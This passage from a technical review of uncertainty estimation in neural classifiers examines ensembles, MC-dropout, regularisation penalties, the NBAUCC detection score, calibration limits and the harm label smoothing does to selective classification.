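| 5 | 1.61 | 70% | 35% |
| 10 | 2.30 | 100% | 50% |
| 100 | 4.61 (2.30 with 10 classes) | 100% | 100% |

With 100 classes, a standard ensemble of five can thus gain at most 1.61 of the 4.61 nats from disagreement. Suppose each of the five members is 95% sure of a different class and spreads the other 5% evenly over the remaining 99. The entropy of each member is

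−0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln(0.05/99) = 0.05 + 0.38 = 0.43 nats

In the average, each of the five favoured classes has a probability of 0.190 and each of the other 95 has 0.0005. The entropy of the average is

−5 × 0.190 ln 0.190 − 95 × 0.0005 ln 0.0005 = 1.58 + 0.36 = 1.94 nats

Mutual information accounts for 1.51 of these 1.94 nats, close to its limit of 1.61, which means the members disagree almost as much as they can. The entropy is still only 42% of its maximum, but confidence has dropped from 0.95 to 0.19, so a confidence threshold would easily flag this input.

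For the averaged prediction of five members to reach an entropy of 4.5 nats, the members' own entropies must average at least 2.9 nats. A larger ensemble could have more confident members, but with members as confident as those in the example, it would need at least 36 to reach 4 nats, each favouring a different class. An ensemble of five ordinary networks can therefore come close to a uniform output over 100 classes only on inputs where the individual networks are already quite uncertain.

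MC-dropout can draw many more members from one network. With 100 passes the limit is 4.61 nats, equal to the maximum entropy for 100 classes, so the constraint is how similar the predictions are under different masks rather than the number of members.

### Is the dropout rate a measure of ignorance?

The dropout rate strongly affects how much predictions vary between dropout masks. At a rate of zero, every pass gives the same prediction, so mutual information is zero. Gal and Ghahramani gave a theoretical reason to treat this variation as a measure of model uncertainty.

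Their argument starts from Bayesian inference, which treats the weights of a network as unknown quantities. Training data turn a prior distribution over weights into a posterior, and the ideal prediction averages over all weights in proportion to their posterior probability. For a deep network nobody can compute this posterior exactly. Variational inference replaces it with a simpler distribution q, chosen to minimise the KL divergence from q to the posterior. In MC-dropout, q consists of the learned weight matrices with random columns set to zero, and minimising the divergence amounts to minimising

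−∫ q(ω) ln p(Y | X, ω) dω + KL(q(ω)‖p(ω))

Here ω is the set of all weights, X and Y are the training inputs and labels, and p(ω) is the prior. The integral measures how badly the masked networks fit the data. Estimating it with one random mask per example gives the ordinary dropout loss, and the KL term becomes approximately weight decay. Ordinary dropout training is therefore approximate Bayesian inference, and each test-time pass uses weights drawn from q. The posterior being approximated is that of a deep Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions built in layers.

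The main objection to treating the dropout distribution as a posterior is that it need not narrow as evidence accumulates. In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) prove that duplicating the dataset leaves the distribution unchanged. The training loss is an average over examples, so copying every example a thousand times does not change the loss, the best weights or the distribution of masked networks. A Bayesian posterior would become much narrower, because each copy would count as a new observation. Osband and colleagues admit that the lemma is somewhat contrived, but it exposes the real problem that the dropout rate does not depend on the data.

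The lemma keeps weight decay fixed, while Gal and Ghahramani's derivation weakens it as the dataset grows. Weakening it seems unlikely to help, because weaker decay allows larger weights, and at a fixed dropout rate larger weights make the passes differ more.

*Concrete Dropout* (Gal, Hron and Kendall, 2017) argues that the dropout rate must be fitted to the data. The KL term in the training loss is lower when the masks are more random, which pushes the rate towards 0.5. This term's weight is inversely proportional to the number of examples, so with more data the fit to the data matters more and pushes the rate towards zero. Gradient descent cannot adjust the rate through on-or-off masks, so Gal and colleagues replace them with continuous values that are nearly always close to 0 or 1. They tested the method on points scattered around a straight line. With 10 points, the learned rates were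 near 0.5 in every layer. With 10,000 points, the rates were between 0.2 and 0.4, and the predictions were less spread out.

This answers the objection only for networks that learn their dropout rate. Osband and colleagues accept that learning the rate improves the approximation but note that it gives no guarantee on the remaining error. Fixed rates are more common, and Gal and colleagues report that the vast majority of vision models kept a rate of 0.5 because tuning it by hand was impractical.

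Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, also object to the shape of the distribution. All the masked networks come from a single weight vector with some entries set to zero, so their positions reflect the method rather than the data. In a regression model with ten weights, none of the 1,024 functions dropout produced was the true one, so the true function had zero probability. This is a good argument against calling the result a posterior, but a weaker one against using it, because five separately trained networks are also a finite set that almost certainly leaves out the true function.

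The decomposition of entropy does not require a Bayesian justification. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggest treating dropout with an untuned rate as an ensemble whose members share weights, which leaves open how much this sharing reduces disagreement between members.

### Why separately trained networks disagree more

At a dropout rate of 0.1, an average of 90% of the units active under one mask are also active under another. The two masked networks use the same weights for those units, so they share largely the same features. If an unfamiliar image strongly activates a misleading feature, most masked networks will keep that feature and make the same mistake. The members of a deep ensemble start from different weights and learn their features separately. Training makes their predictions agree on the training images but does little to make them agree on other inputs.

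Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (*Deep Ensembles*, 2019) tested this idea by comparing the functions that networks compute. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from several random initialisations and also made variants of single trained networks, using dropout masks and other methods. They mainly measured how often two networks predicted different classes for the same image. In a two-dimensional map that places similar sets of predictions close together, the dropout variants stayed near the network they came from, while the independently trained networks were far apart.

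Making predictions worse easily increases disagreement, since two inaccurate networks can be wrong in different ways. Fort and colleagues therefore divided the disagreement by the error rate of the sampled network and plotted the result against accuracy. Independent training gave a better combination of diversity and accuracy than dropout, both for a small network with 64% accuracy and for a ResNet with 90%. The gap widened with harder tasks and more powerful networks, including a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Raising the dropout rate is thus a poor substitute for separate training, because it increases disagreement but reduces accuracy too much. They reached the same conclusions using the KL divergence between predicted probabilities, which is closer to mutual information.

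A regression experiment separates the effect of dropout masks from that of random starts. In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) trained small dropout networks on a curve with a gap in the middle of the data. The predictions of one network under different masks spread about equally everywhere, including in the gap, where the spread should grow. It did grow there when they combined networks trained from different random seeds. The shape of the spread was even closer to that of their Bayesian benchmarks when the combined networks did not use dropout, which suggests that the random starts produced the increase. But in Gal and Ghahramani's own regression test, the spread of a much larger dropout network did grow beyond the end of the data.

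### How much does entropy rise in practice?

In an early comparison of the two methods' entropy on unknown classes, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers on MNIST digits and tested it on digits and on letters from the NotMNIST dataset. They plotted histograms of predictive entropy for each method with increasing numbers of members, counting each dropout pass as a member. Both methods kept entropy low on digits. On letters, the deep ensemble's entropy increased much faster than MC-dropout's as members were added. MC-dropout still had a peak near zero, so it remained confident about some of the letters. The ensemble's members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

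The pattern was the same for networks trained on SVHN digits and tested on CIFAR-10 objects. The ImageNet experiment used dogs as the known classes and everything else as unknown. It included only ensembles, and uncertainty on the unknown classes again improved with more members.

Because the comparison used equal numbers of members, the ln M limit was the same for both methods and cannot explain the difference. The dropout masks must have produced members that were more alike, more confident or both. Using equal numbers favours the ensemble in another way, since dropout could have used more passes without further training. The histograms are ten years old and mostly come from small networks. They show the level of entropy but do not measure how well it separates known from unknown inputs.

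*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) reports mean predictive entropy and Jensen–Shannon divergence for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. For equally weighted members, this divergence is the same as mutual information.

| Test images | Single network: entropy | MC-dropout: entropy (mutual information) | Deep ensemble: entropy (mutual information) |
|---|---|---|---|
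| CIFAR-10 | 0.073 | 0.120 (0.022) | 0.136 (0.037) |
| CIFAR-10, severely corrupted | 0.327 | 0.449 (0.088) | 0.593 (0.176) |
| SVHN | 0.480 | 0.608 (0.122) | 0.829 (0.277) |

The separately trained networks disagree more than the dropout masks do on all three sets, and the ratio between the two levels of disagreement grows as the images become less familiar, from 1.7 on CIFAR-10 to 2.3 on SVHN. Disagreement explains only part of the rise in entropy. On SVHN the ensemble's entropy is 0.35 higher than the single network's, but disagreement, measured by mutual information, accounts for only 0.28. The remaining 0.07 must come from members that were less certain on average than the single network. That difference may be chance, since the single network's entropy on SVHN has a 95% confidence interval of ±0.10.

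Mutual information here is also far below its limit, which would be 0.69 nats even with two members. The ensemble's mean entropy on SVHN digits is well under half the maximum for ten classes, although a uniform output would be appropriate for these inputs. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, which the ensemble classifies with 95% accuracy, its entropy is nearly double that of the single network.

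## What did the direct comparison of the three methods find?

Joo and Chung applied all three methods to ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-100, with SVHN house-number digits as the OOD inputs. They first posted the work in 2020 and last revised it in February 2021, so it predates most current architectures. Two of their four penalties, L1 and PER, clearly beat MC-dropout and a deep ensemble on their chosen detection score, NBAUCC. This result is weaker evidence than it first appears, because a classifier can do well on NBAUCC simply by being less confident about everything.

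### Set-up

The basic training recipe was standard, with 200 epochs of gradient descent, a weight decay of 0.0001, randomly cropped and flipped images, and a learning rate that started at 0.1 and fell tenfold after epoch 100 and again after epoch 150. Joo and Chung set aside 10,000 training images for validation. For each penalty, they tried four strengths and trained five networks with the one that gave the highest validation accuracy.

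They chose the penalty strengths based on accuracy rather than on entropy on SVHN. For PER they kept 1.0, the largest of the four strengths they tried, so the search may have stopped too early.

For MC-dropout, Joo and Chung searched over several dropout rates (the lists in the text and a caption differ) and averaged 100 passes per image. The deep ensemble had five networks. MC-dropout was the only Bayesian method in the comparison because, they explained, the others would have required changes to the architecture or the optimiser, making a fair comparison difficult.

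### Calibration

| ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 | Accuracy (%) | NLL | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 74.64 | 1.31 | 13.95 |
| Vanilla with temperature scaling | 74.64 | 1.15 | 8.41 |
| L1 | 76.28 | 1.27 | 7.77 |
| Squared L2 | 75.84 | 1.07 | 5.52 |
| Sliced Wasserstein | 76.27 | 1.10 | 7.02 |
| PER | 76.23 | 1.15 | 4.67 |

Every penalty improved on the vanilla network in all three columns and had a lower ECE than temperature scaling. PER cut the ECE by two thirds. The standard deviation of ECE across the five runs was at most 0.31 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

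No single penalty was best in every setting. On CIFAR-10, the sliced Wasserstein penalty had the lowest ECE, 2.12% compared with 4.06% for the vanilla ResNet-50. With VGG-16, PER reduced the ECE from 16.9% to 6.5% on CIFAR-100 but only from 4.96% to 4.79% on CIFAR-10.

Joo and Chung fitted the temperature on one half of the test set, measured the result on the other half, and then swapped the halves. They point out that this favours temperature scaling, because in practice the held-out images would have to come from the training set. However, they had already set aside 10,000 training images to choose the penalty strengths, and they could have used the same images to fit the temperature.

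Joo and Chung give no accuracy or ECE for MC-dropout or the ensemble, so the calibration results cover only part of the comparison. The case for penalties over those two methods is based on entropy densities and NBAUCC.

### Where the entropy went

A density curve shows how common each level of entropy is within a group of images. The vanilla network was less certain about SVHN digits than about CIFAR-100 images, but most of its predictions on the digits were still fairly confident. In the penalised networks, the curves for misclassified images and SVHN digits were concentrated near the maximum entropy of 4.61 nats. MC-dropout and the ensemble also moved the curves towards the maximum, but left them well below it.

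Disagreement among M predictions cannot exceed ln M, which helps to explain why the ensemble of five fell short. MC-dropout used 100 passes, which makes the limit too high to matter, so it must have fallen short because its dropout masks gave similar predictions.

Joo and Chung treat the distance from the maximum entropy as a failing, which is fair for house numbers but less so for errors. The position of the curve also does not determine how well a threshold would separate errors from correct predictions. A threshold would easily separate errors with an entropy of about 2 nats from correct predictions with about 0.1. If another network gives its errors 4.5 nats and many of its correct predictions 4, the errors are closer to the maximum but harder to pick out.

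### How NBAUCC works

To turn the curves into a detection score, Joo and Chung used the normalised bounded area under the calibration curve (NBAUCC). It comes from Kong, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data*, a study of text classifiers. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a confidence threshold and flag every input whose confidence is below it.
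2. Compute the precision (the share of flagged inputs that are bad) and the recall (the share of bad inputs that are flagged).
3. Combine them into the F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 1 for perfect detection and 0 if no bad input is flagged.
4. Repeat for 50 evenly spaced thresholds up to a fixed bound and average the F1 scores.

With a bound of 0.5, the thresholds are 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.50. "Bad" means misclassified in one test and OOD in the other.

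Kong and colleagues argue for this score with two imaginary classifiers, each tested on two familiar and two unfamiliar inputs:

| Classifier | Confidence, familiar inputs | Confidence, unfamiliar inputs | AUROC | NBAUCC, bound 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | 0.90, 0.95 | 0.80, 0.85 | 1 | 0 |
| Well calibrated | 0.90, 0.95 | 0.10, 0.15 | 1 | 0.773 |

Both classifiers rank the inputs perfectly, so AUROC cannot tell them apart. The miscalibrated one never has a confidence below 0.5, so no threshold up to the bound flags anything and its NBAUCC is zero. For the other classifier, thresholds up to 0.10 flag nothing, thresholds from 0.11 to 0.15 flag one unfamiliar input (an F1 of 0.67), and thresholds from 0.16 upwards flag both (an F1 of 1). The average over 50 thresholds is 0.767. (The published 0.773 is what 25 thresholds would give.)

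They argue that the well-calibrated classifier is more practical because it works with any threshold between 0.15 and 0.9, while the miscalibrated one needs a threshold between 0.85 and 0.9. Someone who has to pick a threshold without having seen any unfamiliar inputs is much more likely to succeed with the wider range. This is a good argument, although familiar data alone is often enough to choose a threshold. A common approach is to pick the threshold that accepts, say, 95% of validation inputs, so that it adapts to how confident the classifier is.

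Kong and colleagues also argue that thresholds above 0.5 are unreasonable, because a calibrated classifier should have low confidence on misclassified and OOD inputs. This does not follow for misclassified inputs, because even a perfectly calibrated classifier makes some errors with high confidence. If such a classifier's confidence never falls below 0.5, its NBAUCC for error detection is zero.

### The detection scores

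Joo and Chung report NBAUCC with a bound of 0.5, as a percentage:

| Method | Detecting errors | Detecting SVHN digits |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 1.55 | 15.98 |
| MC-dropout, 100 passes | 5.94 | 31.28 |
| Deep ensemble, 5 networks | 0.59 | 28.46 |
| L1 | 9.53 | 55.51 |
| Squared L2 | 6.85 | 31.47 |
| Sliced Wasserstein | 5.10 | 31.63 |
| PER | 10.24 | 49.77 |

L1 and PER lead in both columns by a wide margin. The other two penalties do not clearly beat MC-dropout. On misclassified inputs, MC-dropout scored higher than the sliced Wasserstein penalty and slightly lower than squared L2. On SVHN digits, it was within 0.4 points of both, a gap that means little without a spread between runs for MC-dropout. The results therefore support a claim about L1 and PER more than one about explicit regularisation in general.

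All the scores for errors are low. A detector with no false alarms would match PER's 10.24 if it caught only 5.4% of the errors at every threshold. To match L1's 55.51 on SVHN digits, it would have to catch 38% of the digits. But the two columns can't be meaningfully compared with each other, because F1 also depends on how common bad inputs are in the test set.

The low error-detection scores also limit how the density curves can be interpreted. With 100 classes, a prediction with entropy above 4.18 nats must have confidence below 0.2, so every threshold from 0.20 to 0.50 would flag it. If a quarter of a network's errors had that much entropy and half of all flagged images were errors, F1 would be at least 0.33 at 31 of the 50 thresholds, and NBAUCC would be at least 20. PER scored about half that, so far fewer than a quarter of its errors can have been close to maximum entropy, unless most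 of its low-confidence predictions were correct.

The detection scores also don't match the calibration results. Among the four penalties, L1 had the worst NLL and ECE but the best detection score on SVHN house numbers. Squared L2 had the best NLL and the second-best ECE, yet it detected the house numbers no better than MC-dropout did. These results are compatible, because calibration on CIFAR-100 images need not carry over to house numbers, but they show that a high NBAUCC is poor evidence of good calibration.

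### Does NBAUCC reward low confidence as such?

A small example shows how much the score depends on the level of confidence. Suppose a ten-class network classifies two inputs correctly and two wrongly, each time spreading the remaining probability evenly over the other nine classes. Temperature scaling then lowers all four confidences without changing their order.

| Temperature | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Mean confidence | AUROC | NBAUCC, bound 0.5 |
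|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.997, 0.978 | 0.858, 0.691 | 0.88 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.858, 0.691 | 0.451, 0.332 | 0.58 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.451, 0.332 | 0.232, 0.190 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.51 |
| 1000 | 0.101, 0.101 | 0.100, 0.100 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.53 |

The network is correct on two of the four inputs, and its mean confidence is closest to this accuracy at a temperature of 2. But NBAUCC doubles when the temperature rises to 4, and is highest when the output is almost uniform for every input. At that point, every threshold from 0.11 upwards flags all four inputs, including the two correct predictions.

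Dividing the vanilla ResNet-50's logits by a large enough number would likewise beat every method in Joo and Chung's table. The model's confidence on every image would fall between 0.01 and 0.02, while its accuracy would stay at 74.64%. Every threshold from 0.02 to 0.50 would then flag the whole test set, which gives an F1 of 0.40 because about a quarter of the images are errors. The NBAUCC for error detection would be about 40, almost four times PER's score, even though the detector would not separate right answers from wrong ones at any of the thresholds.

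The ECE results show that none of the penalised networks did anything so extreme. But the calculation shows that a higher NBAUCC can come from lower confidence, better ranking or both, and we cannot tell from the scores alone how much each contributed to PER's or L1's lead.

Temperature scaling had a large effect in Kong and colleagues' own experiments. They fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to classify texts by topic on six datasets and tested both error detection and OOD detection on each. Temperature scaling raised NBAUCC in all 12 tests. With 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts on 20 topics, as the training data and sentences from film reviews as the OOD inputs, the score rose from 21.65 to 32.64. Temperature scaling beat MC-dropout with ten passes in 10 of the 12 tests. Kong and colleagues write elsewhere that temperature scaling cannot improve calibration on OOD data, which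 is hard to reconcile with these results. Slight changes in the inputs' ranking may explain a small part of the increase.

The most important control missing from Joo and Chung's detection results is a temperature-scaled network. They had already fitted a temperature of 2.36 to a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, and measuring that network's NBAUCC would have shown how much of the gain from a penalty is available without retraining.

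### Why did the ensemble score below the vanilla network?

The ensemble's score of 0.59 on errors is the strangest result in the table. An ensemble averages its members' predicted probabilities, so its confidence on any image, meaning its largest probability, cannot exceed its members' average confidence. As we would expect, the ensemble scored nearly twice as high as the vanilla network on SVHN digits, but it scored less than half as high on errors.

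The bound of 0.5 puts ensembles at a disadvantage. Suppose five networks are each 95% confident, and three choose the same wrong class while two choose the right one. Their averaged prediction has a confidence of 0.57 in the wrong class. Although this is well below 0.95, NBAUCC counts the error as a miss at every threshold, as it would if all five networks had agreed. If the networks instead split two, two and one across three classes, confidence falls to 0.38, and only the top 12 of the 50 thresholds would flag the error.

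Averaging can also remove the errors that are easiest to detect. When one network misclassifies an image with low confidence, averaging its output with those of the other four may correct the prediction. The image then no longer counts as an error, and it becomes a false alarm if the ensemble's confidence is still below the threshold. The errors that remain are more often the ones on which the networks agree. If four networks give the same wrong class a probability of 0.95 and the fifth gives it 0.40, the average is 0.84, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag the fifth network's prediction on its own but not the ensemble's.

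These effects explain why an ensemble might gain little on this score, but probably not why it would lose so much. A score of 0.59 is equivalent to catching 0.3% of the errors without false alarms. On a hundred-class problem where single networks are wrong a quarter of the time, five separately trained networks should give three or more different answers on a fair number of their errors. In Zamyatin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, described in the previous section, an ensemble had nearly double the entropy of a single network even on ordinary test images.

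There may therefore be a mistake in the calculation or the table, though there is no direct evidence of one. Joo and Chung don't report the ensemble's accuracy or the spread between repeated ensembles, both of which would help to settle this. Until someone repeats the measurement, 0.59 is not good evidence that ensembles are worse than single networks at detecting errors.

### What else the comparison left out

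The ensemble in this experiment was also basic. Temperature scaling works on an averaged prediction as well as on a single network's, and it can raise entropy beyond the ln M limit. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) reports that tuning weight decay, temperature and early stopping for the ensemble as a whole, instead of for each network separately, generally matched or improved performance. A temperature-scaled ensemble would have competed better with the penalties, especially on a score that depends so much on the level of confidence.

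Both detection tests used only confidence. Joo and Chung acknowledge that MC-dropout and ensembles also provide mutual information, which a single penalised network cannot, but they did not use it in their comparison.

SVHN was the only OOD dataset, and it is an easy one because photographed house numbers look little like the animals, plants and objects of CIFAR-100. Kong and colleagues found that results can depend heavily on the choice of OOD data. An ordinary BERT classifier trained on all 20 newsgroup topics scored 21.65 when the OOD inputs were film-review sentences. When they trained it on 15 of the topics and used the other five as OOD inputs, it scored 2.66. The confidence penalty's lead over MC-dropout also shrank, from 22 points to 5. A large lead on SVHN may likewise be much smaller on photographs of unseen animals.

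### Revisions, peer review and replication

The first version of Joo and Chung's paper was titled *Deep Learning Requires Explicit Regularization for Reliable Predictive Probability*. It compared the three methods only through entropy densities for CIFAR-100 and SVHN images, and a later revision added the NBAUCC scores. The paper does not seem to have been peer reviewed. *Taejong Joo*, a bibliographic database page with publications up to 2024, gives a conference for another of Joo's papers from the same year but lists this one only as a preprint, though such lists can be incomplete.

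Nobody appears to have replicated the full comparison. Kong and colleagues' experiments come closest to an independent check, but they used text instead of images and tested the confidence penalty instead of the four logit penalties. They also left out ensembles because fine-tuning several language models would have taken too much computation. With a bound of 0.5, the confidence penalty beat MC-dropout in all 12 tests, which agrees with the results for L1 and PER.

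Kong and colleagues also report the scores for higher bounds. For error detection on 20 Newsgroups, they were:

| Upper bound on the threshold | Plain BERT | Temperature scaling | MC-dropout | Confidence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.86 | 5.74 | 5.28 | 10.35 |
| 0.7 | 8.70 | 13.72 | 14.21 | 20.04 |
| 1.0 | 18.48 | 23.58 | 24.58 | 25.68 |

The confidence penalty's error-detection score is almost twice MC-dropout's with a bound of 0.5, but only 4% higher with a bound of 1. The ratio also falls on the other five datasets, and MC-dropout ends up slightly ahead on the two built from Web of Science, a collection of scientific abstracts. The gap would narrow somewhat anyway, because every method flags nearly everything when the threshold is close to 1. But most of the penalty's advantage in these tests came from errors whose confidence it lowered to below 0.5, while MC-dropout left many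 similar errors above 0.5.

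## Does more entropy make errors easier to pick out?

Raising predictive entropy does not reliably make errors easier to pick out, and label smoothing usually makes them harder to pick out. A training penalty lowers confidence on correct predictions as well as wrong ones, so detection improves only if the wrong ones fall below correct ones in the confidence ranking. A calibrated classifier has to make some of its mistakes with high confidence, so maximum entropy on every error is the wrong target.

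### How confident should a classifier be when it is wrong?

Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier makes 1,000 predictions, 800 with confidence 0.95 and 200 with confidence 0.5.

| Confidence | Predictions | Right | Wrong | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 800 | 760 | 40 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 71% |

Of the 140 errors, 40 are among the 800 predictions with a confidence of 0.95, which is the 5% error rate a calibrated classifier should have at that confidence. On a hundred-class problem, the entropy of each of these predictions can be at most 0.43 nats, out of a possible 4.61. Lowering the confidence of all 800 would make the classifier underconfident, and lowering it only for the 40 errors would require a way to tell them from the 760 correct predictions.

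The same holds at every level of confidence. If a share f(c) of all predictions has confidence c, then errors with that confidence make up a share f(c) × (1 − c) of all predictions. Errors become rarer as confidence rises, but they disappear only at a confidence of 1.

A calibrated classifier could have maximum entropy on every error only in an extreme case. With K classes, every error would have a confidence of 1/K, so all predictions with higher confidence would be right, and calibration would require their confidence to be 1. A classifier with 75% accuracy on 100 classes would need to classify 74.75% of the images correctly with a confidence of 1, and have a confidence of 1/100 on the other 25.25%. Many real images fall between these extremes of difficulty, so maximum entropy on every error is generally incompatible with calibration.

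*Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022) analyses a case in which the best possible classifier is known. There are two classes, the labels are noisy, and the classifier averages over all weight vectors in proportion to their posterior probability. The paper proves that this classifier is perfectly calibrated. With ten training examples per input dimension and moderate noise, it still gets 17.3% of new inputs wrong. Its confidence takes every value and is often close to 1, so it makes some mistakes with high confidence. Even a classifier that used the true weights would get 14.8% wrong.

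Confident errors also remain under the best possible ranking. Ranking predictions by their true probability of being right, if we knew it, would give the lowest achievable risk at any coverage. In the example with 1,000 predictions, the AUROC for detecting errors is 0.80, and no score can do better if nothing else distinguishes the predictions within each group.

### Label smoothing makes selective classification worse

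*Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) compares risk-coverage curves for the same networks trained with and without label smoothing on ImageNet and Cityscapes, a set of street scenes in which the network classifies each pixel. The runs differed only in the smoothing strength α and used no other training techniques that alter the labels.

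Label smoothing slightly reduced the error rate when the networks answered every input. As the networks rejected more inputs, the smoothed ones soon did worse than those trained with plain cross-entropy, and stronger smoothing widened the gap. When Xia and colleagues required an error rate of at most 1% on ImageNet, every smoothed network had to reject almost all the images. In one street scene, both kinds of network mistook part of the pavement for road, but the smoothed one was extremely confident in this error and the other much less so.

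The curves were very similar when the score was entropy instead of maximum softmax probability. Smoothing also worsened the ranking for a DenseNet (another convolutional design) on CIFAR-100, a recurrent network on film reviews and, to a lesser extent, small networks on two tables of customer data. Xia and colleagues retrained their models with new random seeds and data splits for the final version of February 2025, which may have changed the numbers slightly.

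They credit Zhu and colleagues with reporting the problem earlier, for convolutional networks at a single smoothing strength, in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2022) and a 2024 follow-up. The new work tests more architectures and tasks and offers an explanation. It also suggests why some very accurate public ImageNet models are poor at selective classification. Many were trained with smoothing, which is so common on ImageNet that papers sometimes don't mention it.

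### The suppression gradient

The harm is surprising. If the true probability of the top class is q, the smoothed target is (1 − α)q + α/K, which rises with q, so a network that fitted these targets perfectly would rank inputs as it would without smoothing. Xia and colleagues therefore look for the cause in inputs the network fits badly.

Let qₖ be the true probability of class k and pₖ the probability the network gives it. The expected gradients with respect to the logit of class k are

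cross-entropy: pₖ − qₖ

label smoothing: pₖ − (1 − α)qₖ − α/K

Subtracting the first from the second leaves αqₖ − α/K, which they call the suppression gradient. For the predicted class, qₖ is the probability that the prediction is right, or 1 − P_error. The suppression gradient on the top logit is therefore

α(1 − P_error) − α/K

A positive gradient lowers the logit during training, so smoothing lowers it further, strongly when the prediction is likely to be right and weakly when it is likely to be wrong. The term α/K is the same for every class, so it does not affect the probabilities.

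Suppose two predictions both have a confidence of 0.9 on a problem with 1,000 classes and α = 0.1, but one has a 5% chance of being wrong and the other a 90% chance.

| Prediction | Cross-entropy gradient | Added by smoothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely right (P_error = 0.05) | −0.050 | +0.095 | +0.045 |
| Likely wrong (P_error = 0.90) | +0.800 | +0.010 | +0.810 |

Smoothing adds nearly ten times as much downward push to the prediction whose confidence is justified as to the one that is likely wrong. Training still lowers the likely wrong prediction much faster, but the difference between the two gradients shrinks from 0.85 to 0.765.

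The contrast is sharper when each image has a single definite label. Smoothing adds α − α/K to the gradient of the top logit if the prediction is right and −α/K if it is wrong. When the prediction is wrong, the α − α/K term applies to the correct class instead. Compared with cross-entropy, smoothing then pushes the correct logit down and the wrong top logit up, which helps the wrong class stay ahead. Zhou and colleagues' decomposition of the smoothing loss, described earlier, has the same flaw.

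Xia and colleagues checked this account on evaluation images by comparing predictions with similar confidence. Wrong predictions had higher top logits than correct ones in the smoothed ResNet-50, as the suppression gradient implies, but about the same top logits in the network trained with cross-entropy.

The gradient argument has a weakness, however, which is that it depends on how the two losses are scaled. Dividing the smoothed loss by 1 − α leaves its minimum where it was, and in plain gradient descent it has the same effect as a higher learning rate. The difference from cross-entropy on the top logit then becomes

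α/(1 − α) × (confidence − 1/K)

This expression does not contain P_error, so two predictions with the same confidence get the same extra push, whether they are right or wrong. The imbalance in the original version arises because smoothing gives the labels only 1 − α of their usual weight. In the table above, the difference between the gradients shrinks by this factor, from 0.85 to 0.9 × 0.85. Any penalty reduces the labels' relative weight in the loss, so although the argument makes the harm plausible, it does not show that label smoothing is a special case.

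Xia and colleagues suggest that the effect was weaker on tabular data because networks fit such data well, which leaves less imbalance. This explanation is in tension with the experiments by Singh and colleagues described below. In those, smoothing did the most damage on CIFAR-10, where the ordinary network classified 99.99% of its training images correctly, and much less on ImageNet, where training accuracy was about 78%. For the explanation to hold on CIFAR-10, the imbalance would have to arise early in training, or from test images that differ too much from the training images to be affected in the same way.

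### Photographs mixed with sketches

If smoothing does the most harm on inputs that a network fits badly, adding such inputs to the test should increase the harm. Xia and colleagues combined 40,000 ImageNet photographs with the 50,889 drawings of ImageNet-Sketch, which show the same thousand classes. The drawings have correct labels, but the networks were trained only on photographs. Each ResNet-50 then answered only for the 9,088 images, a tenth of the combined set, on which it was most confident.

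| Training | Photographs answered | Errors | Sketches answered | Errors | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 7,940 | 94 | 1,148 | 74 | 1.8% |
| Smoothing, α = 0.1 | 7,422 | 174 | 1,666 | 296 | 5.2% |
| Smoothing, α = 0.2 | 6,808 | 225 | 2,280 | 549 | 8.5% |
| Smoothing, α = 0.3 | 6,726 | 258 | 2,362 | 647 | 10.0% |

Even the common setting of α = 0.1 nearly tripled the number of errors among the most confident answers. The increase was greatest for sketches, where errors rose fourfold at α = 0.1 and almost ninefold at α = 0.3. The smoothed networks were also confident about more sketches. The pattern was similar but weaker with a vision transformer, where errors rose from 125 under cross-entropy to 548 at α = 0.3.

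All four networks answered the same number of images, so these differences come from accuracy or ranking, not from average confidence. Smoothing lowered the error rate on the combined set, which rules out accuracy and leaves ranking as the cause. Adjusting the entropy threshold to the smoothed network's lower confidence would not solve the problem, because it would not change the ranking.

### Repairing the ranking after training

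Much of the lost ranking can be recovered without retraining. Cattelan and Silva, in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2024), proposed logit normalisation, which Xia and colleagues applied to their smoothed networks. It replaces confidence with a different score:

1. Subtract the mean of the logits from each logit.
2. Divide the result by its p-norm, (Σ|zₖ|^p)^(1/p).
3. Use the largest normalised logit as the confidence score.

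They chose p from the whole numbers 1 to 8, using whichever gave the best risk-coverage curve on held-out images. As with temperature scaling, the predicted class stays the same.

Softmax depends on the differences between logits, while the normalised score depends on their ratios. Take two predictions over 100 classes, each with two large logits and the remaining 98 logits equal:

| Two largest logits | Other logits | Softmax confidence | Normalised score, p = 5 |
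|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 6 | −0.14 | 0.86 | 0.958 |
| 10 and 8 | −0.18 | 0.88 | 0.945 |

In both rows the top logit leads by 2. Softmax gives the second prediction slightly more confidence, but its normalised score is lower because 10 is only 1.25 times 8, while 8 is 1.33 times 6. Among predictions with similar confidence, the normalised score is therefore higher for those with smaller top logits. In a smoothed network these predictions are more often correct, so the ranking improves.

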